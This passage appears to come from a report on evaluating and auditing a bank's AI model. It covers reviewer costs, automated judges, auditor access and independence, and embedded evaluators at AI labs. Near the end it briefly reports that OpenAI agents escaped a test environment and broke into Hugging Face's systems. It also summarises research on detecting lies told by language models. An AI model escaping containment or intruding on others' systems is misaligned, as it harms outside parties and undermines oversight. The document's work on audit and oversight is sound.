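The bank therefore has to set out in its protocol, in advance, how it will settle disagreements between reviewers. hamel.dev suggests that reviewers grade separately, discuss their disagreements, clarify the marking guide and regrade the affected cases, with an expert deciding any disagreements that remain. A team looking for failures can keep revising its guide this way. To support a claim about quality, the reviewers should revise the guide on practice conversations and then freeze it. The practice set needs known failures, because 100 random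 conversations would contain only about one serious error.

The second reviewer should read the conversations that the first one marked as serious and a random share of those that the first one passed. Checking only the marked conversations might save the bank time, but the second reviewer could then remove errors from the count but not add any, which makes a pass more likely.

### What the reading costs

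Suppose a review takes five minutes and a reviewer costs the bank £30 an hour:

| Task | Conversations | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly sample for the chart | 300 | 25 | £750 |
| Flagged and unflagged samples together | 800 | 67 | £2,000 |
| Test of the 1% limit that allows 12 errors | about 1,940 | 162 | £4,850 |
| Test of a 0.01% limit that allows none | 29,956 | about 2,500 | £75,000 |
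| Every conversation in one week | 50,000 | 4,167 | £125,000 |

Reviewing the weekly sample takes two-thirds of one full-time job. The 0.01% test would occupy one person for about 67 weeks, and reading everything would take 111 full-time reviewers. A second reader doubles each figure. Five minutes is a reasonable time to review a question about fees, but an agent's record of several hundred steps would take much longer.

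The time needed to find one failure varies even more. If 1% of random conversations contain a serious error, reviewers spend more than eight hours to find each error. When they review conversations that drew complaints, 30% of which contained a serious error, they spend about 17 minutes. Detecting failures also takes more than reading conversations. Anthropic's engineers needed over a week to find and confirm the cause of a single bug in Claude Code.

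hamel.dev's authors report spending 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their own projects. For a system in use, they suggest reading at least 100 fresh conversations every two to four weeks, plus 10 to 20 unusual ones a week in between. At five minutes each, that is roughly three to six hours a week. The bank's weekly chart takes 25 because it needs the same number of random cases even when readers have nothing new to learn from them.

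Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that companies may avoid monitoring because of its cost, and that long agent tasks are a particular problem. One said that suppliers have little reason to build monitoring unless customers want to pay for it. Participants also found it hard to hire qualified experts and to train existing staff, and one warned that a shortage of experts could lead to "blind spots and overconfidence". Another complained that it can take months for a new employee to start, or for an organisation to approve even a study exempt from full ethical review.

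### What an automated judge saves

If an automated judge costs 1p a conversation, the bank can grade a whole week's traffic for £500, compared with £125,000 for human reviewers. The judge also helps reviewers find failures faster. With the judge described earlier, about 23% of flagged conversations contain a serious error, so reviewers take about 22 minutes to find each one.

Before the bank can trust a judge, people must grade examples for it. hamel.dev recommends a separate judge for each kind of failure, with 100 to 200 human-graded examples for each, and weekly maintenance afterwards. Ten judges would need 1,000 to 2,000 gradings, or 83 to 167 hours at five minutes each. The guide advises teams to use ordinary code where a simple rule will do, and to build judges only for failures that persist after they improve the prompt. For instance, code can check whether the customer confirmed a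 payment without anyone grading examples.

The guide suggests holding back 30 to 50 good answers and 30 to 50 bad ones for a final test of the judge. That is enough for triage, but a judge that raises no false alarms on 50 good answers could still have a false-alarm rate of almost 6%, about six times the error rate the bank wants to rule out.

A judge therefore saves much less time in certification. Grading the roughly 4,500 sound conversations needed to measure the judge's false-alarm rate would take 375 hours, more than twice as long as testing the assistant directly. If the bank uses the judge only to supplement human grading, the 20% saving in labels shortens the 162-hour test to about 130 hours. Maintaining the judge could easily take up the hours saved.

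### What a supplier owes after launch

The bank rents its model, so it can't do all the checking itself. Hospitals are in the same position. According to *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026), almost every health system now has a committee and a validation study for a new AI tool. The article's question is who checks the same tool eighteen months later. It also notes that AI features vendors switch on inside existing business software don't go through a committee.

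*'AI is a living organism'* (Dyrda, 2026) also covers vendors' accountability after launch and features informatics chiefs from Endeavor Health and Johns Hopkins Medicine Community Physicians. *Mayo AI chief* (Diaz, 2026) reports that the Mayo Clinic's chief AI officer has found the maintenance costs of clinical AI "far higher" than expected.

The bank could use its contract to require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, keep the old version available while reviewers test the new one, and name an engineer to call when something breaks. Even a cooperative supplier can't certify the assistant, though, because it doesn't see the bank's documents or know the bank's current fees.

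### Access and independence

People close to a system can see more of it, but they usually depend more on those who want it to pass:

| | What they can see | Whom they depend on | Best use at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Full records, prompts and code | Managers whose results they report | Diagnosing and repairing faults |
| Contracted evaluators | Whatever the contract allows | The bank, which may not renew | Scarce expertise and second grading |
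| Outside auditor | Samples and records, often with limits | Often the bank, which pays the fee | Checking the claim |
| Users | Their own conversations and what happened next | Nobody at the bank | Failures that staff did not imagine |

Users may be the only people who know whether advice worked, but their feedback is uneven. A participant told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when unhappy. Participants also wanted to reduce the burden on users, who otherwise end up checking the system's answers themselves.

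An internal audit team can be separate from the engineers and still have a conflict of interest. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that auditors who come from technical teams may judge controls they recently helped design. It suggests a cooling-off period and notes advantages to bringing outsiders into important reviews. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) adds that internal audits help developers improve their systems, but outsiders and the public do not regard them as credible. This division fits the bank's two aims fairly well.

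How much access outside auditors need depends on the question they are trying to answer. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated three kinds of audit. In each, a small neural network acted as the auditor, and the researchers varied its size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model's internal activity it could read.

The first task was to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups, and more queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the model's internals. In the second, the auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's response to a different input, and internal access was decisive. The third was to detect lies told by four large language models. Access to a first internal layer helped most, while extra queries and computing power helped modestly. The first two tasks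 used small artificial classifiers, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to commercial systems.

The bank's 1% claim most resembles the first task, because it concerns a rate in the assistant's outputs. To check it, an outside auditor needs many real conversations but little access to the model's internals. The auditor must draw the sample from the full list of conversations, because the bank could leave out bad ones if it chose the sample itself. The auditor should also check that the list is complete, perhaps against the model supplier's invoices. To explain why the errors happened, the auditor would also need the prompts, documents and software logs, and so would have to work much more closely with the bank's engineers.

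### Outside evaluation that continues

Participants in NIST's workshops described third-party evaluations as "often one-off events" and asked how to build something lasting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining periodic deep reviews, extra reviews after major changes or incidents, and continuous automated checks. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions are no longer met.

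Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for developers of the most capable models, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, so readers of today's audits still have to trust some of what the company says.

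METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR assessed risks from the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether a redaction hid a trade secret or a bad result.

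In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. Several organisations quickly proposed terms:

- AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, would bar evaluators that the companies own or govern, or that do other significant business with them. No payment could depend on the findings.
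- GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising urgent concerns.
- Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would have evaluators try to verify or refute developers' specific safety claims. It warns that the arrangement may achieve little if the findings carry no weight in decisions.

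Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside evaluators different levels of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

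An earlier investigation shows how narrow outside access can be. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, this was the only external investigation. It covered seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

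Accountants are entering the field too. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, has partnered with AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1, to offer an independent review of business risks from AI systems. But the Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

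### Does independence change the findings?

An evaluator can be a separate organisation without being independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that many evaluation groups share staff, board members and funders with one another and with the AI industry. One of his examples is an evaluation group whose head used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Such ties are a reason to check an evaluator's work, but they don't show that any particular finding was too lenient. Few people understand these models well, and many who do have worked for the companies that build them.

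*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed published audits of how the parts of AI systems work together and found that most lacked an external, independent auditor. Over half of the documents did not specify an auditor's role. But over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, so the review is better evidence about research than about commercial practice.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment on environmental auditing with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid these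 auditors for accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while repeat measurements found that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not, and the plants they audited later reduced pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from independence and how much from the repeat measurements or the bonuses. A factory's emissions are also easier to remeasure than the quality of mortgage advice. But the auditors under the usual system were already third parties, and that alone did not make their reports accurate.

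The bank could copy the repeat measurements with little work. Suppose an outside auditor reads 1,000 conversations each quarter and leaves five serious errors out of the report. If someone the auditor did not choose regrades a random 100 of the conversations, which takes about eight hours, there is a 41% chance that the sample includes at least one of the five errors. If the auditor left out five errors every quarter and the regrading was also done every quarter, the chance of regrading at least one omitted error within a year would be 88%.
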